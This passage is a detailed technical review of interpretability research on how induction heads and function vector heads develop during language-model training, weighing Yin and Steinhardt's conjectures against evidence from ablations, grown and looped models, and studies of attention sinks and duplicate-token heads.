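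Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the same time as induction heads form, about 15,000 steps before FV scores begin to rise, and then keeps improving gradually. This timing is hard to reconcile with the view that FV heads make few-shot learning work, even though removing FV heads from fully trained models lowers few-shot accuracy far more than removing induction heads does.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produce the first improvement and FV heads the later ones. This is plausible because the accuracy figure averages over very different tasks. Kapl and colleagues list the 19 tasks in their version of the evaluation, which draws on the same sources. The answer is in the prompt for some tasks, such as choosing the first of five words or picking out the animal from a list. Others require a label, such as the topic of a news article. If there are four equally common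 topics, a model that repeats an earlier label will be right about a quarter of the time. A model at the start of training would hardly ever be right, because it wouldn't produce any of the four labels.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already described in-context learning as developing in stages, in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. They studied checkpoints of InternLM2, an open language model, and distinguished three levels that appeared in order during training. At the first level, context lowers the model's loss. At the second, the model answers in the format of the demonstrations. At the third, it finds the pattern that connects the questions to the answers. A model at the second level would already score above zero on a labeling task without having inferred the task.

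The early gains may instead have little to do with either kind of head. Between steps 1,000 and 16,000, a model learns a great deal about words and facts. If it has learned that "Paris" and "France" go together, it may answer "France" after "Paris" whatever the demonstrations show. To test this, researchers could shuffle the answers in the demonstrations at each checkpoint and measure how much accuracy falls. Yin and Steinhardt used such shuffled prompts in fully trained models. Adding the function vector restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

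A few FV heads may already contribute at step 1,000, but only on one or two tasks or too weakly to raise the average score. Some early accuracy might also depend on heads that neither score identifies.

Removing the induction heads from an early checkpoint would help decide between these explanations. If accuracy at step 4,000 collapsed without them, copying would be the likely source of the early gains. Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations on fully trained models, in which FV heads may have taken over work that induction heads did earlier. For now, copying is a good explanation for early success on tasks whose answers appear in the prompt but a poor one for translation or antonyms, so knowing which tasks improve first would also help.

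### Models that grow or reuse their layers

Kapl and colleagues provide evidence from outside the Pythia family. They trained ordinary ("dense"), grown and looped models at three sizes, with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters in the dense versions. At the largest size, the dense model has 36 layers. The grown model reaches the same depth by duplicating four layers at a time, and the looped model does so by running eight of its 28 different layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

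FV heads emerged later than induction heads in all three models. This makes it less likely that the order is specific to Pythia, since the training text, tokenizer and model design all differ. However, Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results don't show how much the timing would vary between runs.

The checkpoints are too far apart to show how long after induction heads the function vector heads form. For the largest models, they are about 4.7 billion tokens apart. Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts that induction heads start to form after about 315 steps, given these models' batch and context sizes. The equation may be less accurate here because these models can't attend across documents within a sequence, but induction heads had probably formed well before the first checkpoint.

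#### How copied layers pass on their heads

Duplicating a layer in the grown model also copies its attention heads, and the copies then train separately. A head that already works can therefore have several descendants at different depths. Of the largest grown model's twelve strongest induction heads, ten descend from two original heads that already had high induction scores before the first duplication. The remaining two descend from two other heads, whose scores were low at first and rose later.

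FV heads are less concentrated by ancestry than induction heads. The twelve strongest descend from eight ancestors, and six of the twelve come from just two of those ancestors. Timing may explain this. According to the published schedule, the first duplication happens around step 2,750, when induction heads already exist but FV heads probably do not. Duplication would then copy finished induction heads, but it would copy the precursors of FV heads before they had become FV heads, and those copies could develop differently.

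The two main ancestors of the induction heads are in the third original layer and those of the FV heads are in the fourth, so the largest families of each kind come from different heads. This doesn't rule out that the FV heads' ancestors once performed induction too, because Kapl and colleagues chose the two groups by their final scores.

The grown model finished with higher induction scores than the dense model but lower FV scores. If induction heads readily turned into FV heads, one might expect the model with stronger induction heads to have stronger FV heads too. This is only weak evidence against a link, since it comes from one run of each model and growing changes much besides the induction heads. Stronger copying could also have reduced the need for FV heads.

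Despite its lower FV scores, the grown model was ahead of the dense one on few-shot tasks at the end of training, after being behind early on, so FV scores do not fully predict few-shot ability. Early duplications briefly lowered both induction and FV scores, which recovered as training continued.

#### Depth and the speed of learning

A separate experiment complicates the finding that model size doesn't affect when a model learns to copy. Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight labeled characters and then a ninth for the model to label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model could find the right one only in the context.

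Over eight runs of each model, ordinary four-layer models learned the task sooner than ordinary twelve-layer models of the same width. Looped and grown models also learned it sooner, and by a million steps almost all the models were close to perfect. Depth therefore delayed in-context learning on this task, whereas in Aoyama and colleagues' language models, size did not affect when induction heads formed. The two experiments used different tasks, and Kapl and colleagues tracked accuracy rather than induction scores. The timing may therefore be independent of size only in language modeling.

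#### Which heads the finished models need

Kapl and colleagues also disabled either FV heads or induction heads in the finished models. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads, sparing the top 2% of the other kind, as Yin and Steinhardt had done. In all three of the largest models, disabling FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did. But when they disabled many induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the dense model did.

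How much a finished model relies on induction heads for few-shot tasks therefore depends partly on how it was built. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models can lose their induction heads with little harm, but they studied ordinary models, and the finding may not hold for models that copy or reuse their layers. At the higher percentages, however, the experiment also removes many heads with only modest induction scores, so some of the damage may come from losing those heads' other functions.

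## Heads that shift from induction to task encoding

The average curves would look the same whether FV heads had once been induction heads or had developed separately, so Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training in the same seven Pythia models. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score, and plotted both scores for each head across the eight checkpoints.

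Many of the heads that ended up as strong FV heads had high induction scores early in training. Their induction scores rose at about the same time as those of the heads that remained induction heads and reached similar levels, then gradually declined while their FV scores rose. None of the heads that ended up as induction heads ever had a high FV score. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that many FV heads evolve from induction heads and that the reverse doesn't happen.

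### How many heads changed

Yin and Steinhardt don't state anywhere in the text, captions or appendix how many heads make this shift. They refer to "some" or "certain" FV heads, or to "multiple instances", and they don't give a threshold for a high early induction score.

However, the number can't be very large. The seven models have 3,136 heads in total, so the top 2% is about 63 FV heads, and around 40 of those are in the two largest models. Pythia-70M has one FV head, and Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have about three each, so two heads could be a majority in either of them.

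The changes in FV score are also small in absolute terms. The plots of individual heads have scales that go up to about 0.04 for Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, and about 0.1 for Pythia-1B. Even a strong FV head in Pythia-6.9B therefore raises the probability of the right answer by only a few percentage points on average across the tasks.

### What "one-way" can mean

The claim that no head changes from an FV head to an induction head depends on Yin and Steinhardt's choice to group heads by their scores at the end of training. A head that is among the strongest induction heads at step 1,000 and among the strongest FV heads at step 143,000 belongs to the FV group. An induction head that turned into an FV head therefore can't appear in the induction group unless it also kept one of the highest induction scores.

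Where the paper reports "no instances of induction heads that develop significant FV capabilities", "induction heads" must mean heads that still rank among the top 2% for induction at the end of training. Otherwise, the sentence would contradict the paper's main finding.

The one-way claim means that no head first encodes tasks and later becomes an induction head. But induction heads appear about 15,000 steps before FV scores begin to rise, so this order was possible only for the few heads that became induction heads late in training.

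Some heads start performing induction late in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) retested every head at each checkpoint of three models with about a billion parameters, including Pythia-1B, and found that the set of heads performing induction changes substantially during training. If half of the roughly 63 final induction heads in the Pythia models had started late, and were drawn at random from all heads, we'd expect fewer than one to be a former FV head, since only 2% of heads are FV heads. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that FV heads can't become induction heads.

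Yin and Steinhardt write in their introduction that many induction heads evolve into FV heads, and in their results section that many FV heads once had high induction scores. The plotted trajectories support only the second claim, because they don't show what happened to all the early induction heads and so can't establish what share of them became FV heads.

To see the difference, suppose a model has 1,000 heads, 20 of which become FV heads, and 12 of those 20 had high induction scores early in training. If only 15 heads had high early scores, then most of them became FV heads. If 200 did, only 6% of them became FV heads. That is still higher than the 1% of the other 800 heads that did, but nearly all the early induction heads would have ended up doing something else. They could have kept copying, for example, or become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token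 regardless of the text.

The comparison would also show whether the fall in induction scores is related to task encoding. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found that even dominant induction heads can lose the induction pattern. If early induction heads commonly lose it whether or not they become FV heads, the decline that Yin and Steinhardt observed may not be part of a shift from induction to task encoding.

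A fair test would track all the heads with high induction scores at, say, step 4,000 through later training. It would compare them with heads in the same layers that had low scores at that step, because induction heads and function vector heads both tend to be in the middle layers.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tracked early induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model and found that they kept copying throughout training. This observation is preliminary and is weak evidence about FV heads, which may not emerge even in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The heads in the still smaller model may therefore have been unable to shift to task encoding.

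### How copying could turn into task encoding

The following sketch of how an induction head could become an FV head is inferred from how heads work, and researchers have not observed the process step by step.

In the prompt "hot:cold, big:small, fast:", an induction head at the last colon attends to "cold" and "small" and wrongly promotes them as the next token. Those positions are still useful to read from, because the prompt shows the task only through the demonstrated answers and how they relate to the words before them.

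By the middle layers, the vector at "cold" can encode something like "opposite of the word before" as well as the word itself. Earlier heads may have brought in information about "hot", and the multilayer perceptrons may have combined it with the information about "cold". The vector at "small" would then encode the same relation and a different word.

Suppose the vector at the $j$-th demonstrated answer is $x_j = u_j + r$, where $u_j$ is specific to the word and $r$ represents the relation that all the demonstrations share. If the head divides its attention equally among $n$ answers, its output is

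$$W_O W_V\, r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_O W_V\, u_j$$

When a head averages over the demonstrated answers, the relation they share keeps its full strength however many demonstrations there are, while the vectors for the individual words partly cancel out. The average of ten unrelated word vectors of equal length, for example, is about a third as long as each one. A head that spreads its attention over all the answers therefore passes on what they have in common better than it passes on any one of them.

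While the head is copying, its value-output matrices mostly pass on the part of $x_j$ that identifies the word. To encode the task, they would have to pass on the part that represents the relation. Training could make this change gradually, since the head already attends to the relevant positions.

The sketch also suggests why the head would change so long after it learned to copy. The head can't pass on the relation until earlier layers have learned to represent it at the answer's position, and passing it on doesn't help until later layers can use it to produce "slow". The model might lose little when the head stops copying, because other induction heads could take over. A head that had never done induction could learn the same job, but it would also have to learn where to attend.

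However, the induction score depends only on attention, so a change in what these heads write can't explain the decline that Yin and Steinhardt found. The heads' attention must have changed too, at least on random tokens.

One possibility is that the heads became more selective. An early induction head responds whenever the current token has occurred before. A later FV head might respond mainly when the text is structured as a list of examples. It would still attend to "cold" and "small" in the antonym prompt but no longer to the matching token in a random sequence.

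### Where FV heads attend

In GPT-J, the function vector heads attend mostly to the demonstrated answers, but only some of them still show the induction pattern on random tokens. Todd and colleagues found high induction scores (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31) in three of the ten strongest function vector heads.

The three heads may have kept an induction head's attention pattern while taking on a new role, and the others may have become more selective. But Todd and colleagues studied only the finished model, so the others may just as well never have been induction heads. They conclude that induction heads help form function vectors, but that other kinds of head also contribute.

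In the simplified antonym prompt, every colon comes before an answer, but Todd and colleagues' default format puts "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. At the last colon, a head that matched only the current token would therefore attend to the inputs "hot" and "big" as much as to the answers "cold" and "small". Since the FV heads attend mainly to the answers, they must use more than the current token, perhaps the "A" before it. An induction head would have to refine its attention to become an FV head, but it would have less to learn than a head that started with no useful pattern.

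#### Induction over roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that FV heads do something similar to induction in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and had it complete a third. If the pattern is ABA, the prompt might be "lamp river lamp, cup seven cup, dog chair", and the answer is "dog". If the pattern is ABB instead, as in "lamp river river", the answer is "chair". The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on what it knows about the words. It got 95% right.

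Yang and colleagues found that three groups of heads handle this task in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, attend from the third item of each example to the earlier item that it repeats. They write down the item's role (A or B) rather than which word it is.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last item of each example and predict which role comes next.
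- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the current example.

The experiment that identified the symbolic induction heads used pairs of prompts with the same correct answer but different patterns, so that the answer played role A in one prompt and role B in the other. A head's output at the end of one prompt was then copied into the other. If the head carried the answer itself, this would change nothing, because both prompts had the same answer. If it carried the role, the model should switch to the other word in the prompt, and for some heads the model's output did shift toward that word.

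Across all heads in the model, this measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the FV score but only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score. Yang and colleagues conclude that the symbolic induction heads and the FV heads are essentially the same.

These results fit parts of the sketch well. The symbol abstraction heads add information about relations to the vector at each example's last item, as the sketch requires of earlier layers. The FV heads then read from those positions and continue a sequence, much as an induction head does, but the sequence consists of roles rather than words. Their outputs also retain some information about the particular words, as one would expect of heads that used to copy, though any head that reads from a word's position might pick up some of it.

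The correlation of 0.82 probably overstates how general the match is, because Yang and colleagues calculated the FV scores on the same ABA and ABB tasks they used to find the symbolic induction heads. A head that matters for these tasks is likely to score high on both measures. The tasks are also extractive, meaning the answer is always in the prompt. The antonym prompt doesn't contain its answer, "slow", so retrieval heads can't find it there and some other part of the model would have to perform the last step.

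The low correlation with the ordinary induction score shows that FV heads and induction heads are largely separate in the trained Llama3-70B. The correlation would be low whether the FV heads started as induction heads and later lost the induction pattern or never had it.

### Two conjectures about the change

Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations for the trajectories. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. In this account, the model first learns the simpler induction mechanism, which helps it learn the more complex FV mechanism. The FV mechanism then gradually replaces induction in these heads because it works better for few-shot tasks.

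The second conjecture, called the combination conjecture, is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head that seems to shift from induction to task encoding would then be doing both, and perhaps other things as well. It would still perform induction, but its induction score would fall because its attention is divided among several functions.

Some heads do more than one kind of copying. In Llama-2-7B, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identifies a head that is the third strongest at copying single tokens but also attends to the ends of multi-token words, as heads that copy whole concepts do. The paper suggests that some heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether a token or a concept. This makes the combination conjecture more plausible, although the evidence concerns two kinds of copying rather than copying and task encoding.

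Yin and Steinhardt prefer the early-version conjecture. But the evidence from the finished models separates the two less well than it may seem to.

#### Overlap in the finished models

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by FV score in twelve finished models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the induction heads were also FV heads.

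The overlap is smaller than it would be if most FV heads were still excellent induction heads, which is evidence against a strong version of the combination conjecture. The results are still consistent with a milder version, because the two scores are related. In most of the models, FV heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for FV scores. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, that means a rank between about 50th and 100th.

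Under the early-version conjecture, the FV heads' relatively high induction scores could remain from when they were induction heads. The conjecture explains less clearly why the induction heads also have relatively high FV scores, since they supposedly never became FV heads. The combination conjecture explains this more naturally, because some heads would do a little of both induction and task encoding.

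However, most heads score close to zero on both measures, so a head at the 90th percentile can still have a low score. Induction heads and function vector heads are also both concentrated in the middle layers. If heads there generally score higher on both measures than heads in the first or last layers, the two scores would be correlated even if no head had ever shifted from induction to task encoding.

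#### Position in the model

Yin and Steinhardt see the slightly deeper position of FV heads as consistent with their conjecture that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. But a head stays in its layer throughout training, except in grown models like those of Kapl and colleagues, so an FV head in layer 14 that began as an induction head must have been in layer 14 then too.

If a random selection of early induction heads had turned into FV heads, the two groups would have about the same average depth. The difference in depth therefore suggests that either deeper induction heads are more likely to change or some of the deeper FV heads were never induction heads. Deeper heads might well change more easily, since the vectors they read already contain more information about relations between words. But the early-version conjecture doesn't imply this, and one could add the same assumption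 to the combination conjecture just as easily.

Researchers could test this by checking whether the early induction heads that became FV heads were, on average, in deeper layers than those that remained induction heads. They would need only the layer numbers of the heads in the published plots, with no new training runs.

#### Ablation with exclusion

The relation between the two scores also affects the results of removing one kind of head. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that induction heads are very important for few-shot learning. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, disabling even a small share of them lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%, bringing it close to chance. On language tasks, the models then did hardly better with examples than without.

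Yin and Steinhardt at first got a similar result. They removed the 1% to 20% of heads with the highest induction scores, then did the same for FV scores. Removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads did. The gap between the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads shrank as they removed more heads.

They suspected that the two lists of removed heads had come to share many heads. In Pythia-6.9B, for instance, 20% of the heads is about 205. Two lists of this length would share around 41 heads even if the scores were unrelated, and the number is probably higher because the scores are related.

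Their solution was ablation with exclusion, which removes heads of one kind but spares any that rank in the top 2% of the other kind. To avoid favoring the FV heads, they identified these heads by their FV scores on 26 tasks and tested the models' few-shot accuracy on 19 others.

In the larger models, removing induction heads then did no more harm than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the effect earlier studies attributed to induction heads came from a few heads that also encode tasks.

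They take the result as support for the early-version conjecture, since induction heads would matter less once FV heads had developed. But the result would be the same if induction heads had never helped FV heads develop, so experiments that suppress copying during training are a better test.

Yin and Steinhardt also cite the result as evidence against the combination conjecture. They argue that if few-shot learning depended on heads that combine induction with something else, heads that only encode tasks should matter less. But removing FV heads that lacked significant induction scores substantially harmed few-shot learning.

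The method doesn't isolate heads that only encode tasks. It spares heads in the top 2% by induction score, but a typical FV head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile, below that cutoff. In the seven models where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads don't overlap, the method spares none of those FV heads. Most of the removed heads may therefore still have performed some induction, as the combination conjecture predicts. Removing only FV heads with induction scores below the median would be a better test, if there are enough of them.

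The argument also assumes that a head that does both induction and task encoding uses both for few-shot tasks. Such a head might instead use induction to predict names in a novel and task encoding to answer antonym prompts. Removing it would then lower few-shot accuracy only because task encoding was lost, so the drop would be little evidence of whether the head also does induction.

#### FV heads that were never induction heads

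Some FV heads have low induction scores at every checkpoint. Yin and Steinhardt admit that their conjecture that induction heads are an early version of FV heads doesn't fully explain these heads. The idea that every FV head combines induction with another mechanism doesn't explain them any better, because they show no sign of induction at any point.

Some of these heads might have been induction heads only briefly. Their induction scores could have risen and fallen between checkpoints, since there were only eight over 143,000 steps. Others might have performed a looser kind of induction, matching words by meaning or by their role in a sentence, which a test on random tokens wouldn't detect.

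The simplest explanation is that there's more than one way to become an FV head. Some heads might begin with the attention pattern of an induction head, while others learn where to attend and what to write without ever copying. In that case, the early-version conjecture would describe a common route to encoding tasks, but not a necessary one. Copying elsewhere in the model could still have helped the heads that never copied to develop. Yin and Steinhardt don't report how many of the 63 or so FV heads had been induction heads, so we can't tell how common the route is. The conjecture would cover most of them if the number were 50, but only about a quarter if it were 15.

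### Following copying as well as attention

The two conjectures differ most clearly on whether the changing heads keep copying. If induction is an early version of task encoding, a head should gradually stop raising the logit of the token it attends to as its FV score rises. If the head performs both functions, it should still copy whenever its attention follows the induction pattern. The trajectories don't show which conjecture is right, because the induction score measures only attention.

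*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* measured copying directly during training, but for concept induction heads rather than FV heads. Concept induction heads copy whole words by meaning and matter for tasks such as translation and antonyms. To measure how well a head copies single tokens, the researchers took its output from a prompt with a repeated random sequence, put it into a prompt without the repetition, and recorded how much the probability of the right next token increased.

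In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept induction heads were good at copying single tokens before they began to copy concepts. This looks much like the change Yin and Steinhardt describe, and here the early heads were definitely copying, not just attending to the right place. But the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, one of the models Yin and Steinhardt studied.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives an example of a fuller record of a single head. It follows a different kind of head through training and reports, at each checkpoint, the share of the head's attention that goes to the second mention of a word and how strongly the head's output points in a particular direction, with a negative value when it points the opposite way.

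A head's attention can fall while its output grows in magnitude. In a model with 160 million parameters, the head's attention jumped from 0.009 at step 2,000 to 0.849 at step 3,000. By step 5,000, its attention had dropped to 0.692, but its output had gone from −1.3 to −4.6. In a model with 410 million parameters, attention fell from 0.722 at step 3,000 to 0.336 at the end of training, while the output went from −0.25 to −2.1.

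This second head's output had grown more than eightfold, although a score based on attention alone would have made it seem less important. The same could be true of the Pythia heads whose induction scores decline. To find out, researchers would need to measure at every checkpoint how much each of these heads attends to the answers in few-shot prompts, how much it attends to the matching token in random sequences, and how much it raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.

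## What else happens to early induction heads

A head whose induction score falls may have started encoding tasks, switched to some other function, or stopped doing much at all. To tell which happened, researchers have to test the head for other functions too.

### Heads change while the computation continues

Researchers already knew that heads can swap functions during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked how Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters perform simple tasks over the course of training. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In most of the models, induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence) detect the repetition of "John". Other heads use this information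 to direct the name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it.

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which produced the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this behavior near the end of training, as a head in the last layer got better at it. The model's performance stayed steady.

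Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the models' method had changed along with the heads. At each checkpoint, they disrupted one group of heads at a time and compared the damage with the damage from disrupting every head that could have contributed to the same step. Each group generally accounted for more than half of the total damage, and this share did not shift sharply when individual heads joined or left the group. This is good evidence that the procedure for this task persists when the heads that carry it out change, though the tasks were easy and all the models were from one family. It also means that an induction head could take on a different function without the model losing its ability to copy.

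Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, found even more movement in OLMo-7B, where they traced which heads contributed to recalling facts such as the capital of Canada. They compared 40 checkpoints with the final model using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined. Heads that contributed to sentences in general stayed much the same. Heads that contributed only to particular answers changed most, with an index of 0.2 between the last of the 40 checkpoints, at 838 billion tokens, and the final model, at 2.7 trillion. The change could have been slow, given the long gap between the two. Many heads also went from inactive to specialized and back again, which suggests that a head with no apparent role at one checkpoint may have one later.

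### Turnover among induction heads

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a June 2026 preprint by Yongzhong Xu, applies the same kind of comparison to induction heads and looks at what the lost heads do afterwards. It covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many alternative multilayer perceptrons. Xu screened every head afresh at each of ten checkpoints per model, although the paper's list of limitations gives eight for OLMoE.

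The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with a random pair A B somewhere in the middle and a second A at the end. A head counts as an induction head if its attention to B is at least 50 times a baseline. The baseline must be the head's average attention to the other positions, because some published ratios are far above 255, the maximum possible if the baseline were perfectly even attention. On that reading, a head with a ratio of 50 puts about 16% of its attention on B.

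Xu compared two sets of heads: those that passed at the first checkpoint where any head passed, and those that passed at the end of training. The Jaccard index between the two sets was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when the cutoff varied from 30 to 100.

These ratios are based on very few heads. The published figures imply that Pythia had five early induction heads, and that two remained at the end and one new one joined them. OLMoE also had five; two remained and two others joined. OLMo had one early head, which remained, and two joined it. Pythia and OLMo therefore have the same index, although early heads lost induction in Pythia but not in OLMo.

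The drop was large in some of the heads that lost the pattern. The ratios of the two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Head 7 in layer 5, a leading early head in Pythia, kept some of the pattern, with its ratio falling from 164 to about 50.

Turnover isn't constant, however. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the companion paper that sets out the method, Xu (2026) reports that a 124-million-parameter model kept the same five induction heads when its training switched from one collection of web pages to another. But the model was already well trained by then, and the second phase lasted only about half a billion tokens.

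### Heads that become attention sinks

Of the six early induction heads that dropped out, four became attention sinks (three in Pythia and one in OLMoE) and two, both in OLMoE, became duplicate-token heads. To test whether they still mattered for induction, Xu set their outputs to zero and counted how often the model's top prediction was B. For comparison, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, in four to eight draws. In the table, $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the effect of removing the named heads and the average effect of removing random ones.

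| Heads removed | Change in accuracy early in training (points) | Change at the end (points) | $z$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE: all three that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE: one that became a sink | not reported | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE: one that became a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 | −5.5 |
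| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | below 0 |
| OLMoE: one that was always a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The heads that became sinks seem to have stopped mattering for induction. Removing the three in Pythia lowered induction performance by 10.2 points early in training but had no effect at the end.

The final scores are too low to measure small effects precisely, though. With all their heads in place, the finished models got only 4.05% (Pythia) and 4.80% (OLMoE) of the sequences right, and a change of 0.3 points is six sequences out of 2,000. Accuracy must have been above 10% at the early checkpoints, or removing heads could not have lowered it as much as it did. Both models therefore got worse at this test during training, which fits poorly with Xu's description of induction as a stable ability carried by changing heads.

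Removing random heads can also have erratic effects. In one random draw for a larger group in Pythia, accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%, and eight more draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu could not find a consistent cause. The safest reading of the Pythia result is that, by the end of training, removing the three former induction heads had about the same effect as removing any three heads from their layers.

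It is unsurprising that the former induction heads became sinks, since most heads do. At a looser cutoff of 30 times the baseline, sinks made up 58% of all heads in the finished Pythia model, 76% in OLMoE and 81% in OLMo. In layer 5 of Pythia, which contains head 7, seven of the eight heads were sinks by the end of training.

The sink label is also weak. The three Pythia heads had first-token ratios of 83 to 184, which on the reading above means they gave the first token only about 25% to 42% of their attention. A head can also be labeled a sink while still doing induction. Xu found one in Pythia-410M with a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, and removing that head alone halved the model's accuracy. Only ablation can show whether a sink still matters for induction.

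The spread of sinks makes the Pythia trajectories that Yin and Steinhardt plotted harder to interpret. When a head attends more to the first token, it attends less to other positions. In Pythia 1B, the share of heads that are sinks rose from 11% to 46% between about 6 billion and 80 billion training tokens, and FV heads emerge during this rise, at about 34 billion. Induction scores could have fallen over this period simply because heads were turning into sinks. Şahin and colleagues also saw induction scores spike and then decay in an ordinary control model.

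Xu's results don't affect the separate evidence from the rise in FV scores, but they do mean that the decline in induction scores adds little to that evidence.

### Heads that become duplicate-token detectors

When the text reaches the second "Durs" in the Dursleys example, an induction head attends to the first "leys", while a duplicate-token head attends to the first "Durs". Head 1 in layer 6 of OLMoE changed from the first pattern to the second. Its ratio for induction fell from 156 to 1, and its ratio for the earlier occurrence rose to 226. It no longer looked like an induction head, but removing it still lowered the model's accuracy by 3.1 of its 4.8 points.

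Another OLMoE head, in layer 3, attended to duplicates at every checkpoint and never showed induction. Removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

These two results are the most convincing in the set, because each concerns a single head and removing random heads did much less damage. The result for OLMoE's whole group of lost heads is harder to judge. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when Xu removed the four final induction heads, but it also fell by 3.5 points when four random heads were removed from the same layers, and only one such random draw was reported.

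It is less clear why a duplicate-token head should matter for copying. Xu argues that finding the earlier occurrence is a step of induction, citing Olsson and colleagues. But the circuit Olsson and colleagues describe has only a previous-token head and an induction head, with no separate step for finding duplicates. In a replication published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found that two-layer models often had just one head of each kind.

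OLMoE might use a variant of this circuit, in which a duplicate-token head passes on the position of the first "Durs" and a later head reads from the position after it. Something like this is plausible because, in the circuits that Tigges and colleagues studied, induction heads and duplicate-token heads send information to the same later heads. One could test this by removing the layer 6 head and checking whether OLMoE's later induction heads still attend to "leys".

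A head with an induction score near zero can still help a model copy, so some of the heads whose induction scores fall in the Pythia plots might still support induction in another role. This is a third possibility besides encoding tasks and being idle, and neither the induction score nor the FV score would detect it.

The evidence for this outcome comes from two heads in one training run of one model, and the preprint reports a separate ablation for only one of them. The details would probably differ in another run. When Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting weights, the resulting models used largely different heads for the same retrieval task.

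### Idle on random text, active in a prompt

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* classifies heads by six attention patterns, all measured on random tokens: induction and attention to the previous token, an earlier duplicate, the first token, the current token and nearby tokens. These don't include task encoding or the copying of whole concepts that *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes. The ablations also measure only whether the model can copy a random token. Random sequences contain no task to encode, so a head that encodes tasks would have to attend somewhere harmless.

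Work on attention sinks suggests that an induction head would attend to the first token when it has nothing to copy. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on sequences of characters. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to repeat the character that came before the trigger. Everywhere else, the multilayer perceptron alone could predict the next character from the current one. The head learned to attend to the preceding character at the triggers and to the first token at all other positions.

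Attending to the first token has little effect on the head's output because the vector that the head reads from it becomes very small. Guo and colleagues show that a small vector makes the first token a better place for unneeded attention, and that the more attention the token receives, the more training shrinks its vector. This feedback depends on softmax, which makes the head's attention weights sum to one. When they replaced softmax with a function that lets total attention fall to zero, the sink did not form.

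Large models have heads like this too. In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 that acts as a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero raised the model's loss considerably on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia, so someone who tested the head only on Wikipedia would have concluded that it does nothing.

An early induction head that became a more selective FV head could look like this, active in the antonym prompt but attending to the first token in a random sequence. In Xu's test, its induction ratio would fall, its first-token ratio would rise, and removing it would not affect copying, as with the three Pythia heads. A head that the model no longer used would give the same results.

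Telling them apart requires a test on few-shot prompts, preferably one that measures more than attention. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of detecting inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they set the heads that seemed inactive to zero and checked whether the models could still answer multiple-choice exam questions after five worked examples. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original. The best indicator was usually the size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. Checking only attention to the first token missed some inactive heads, because a head can also produce almost no output by attending to several tokens with small vectors.

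No published study appears to have followed the same heads through training and measured both their FV scores and whether they become sinks or duplicate-token heads. Yin and Steinhardt measured induction and FV scores, while Xu measured the sink and duplicate-token roles.

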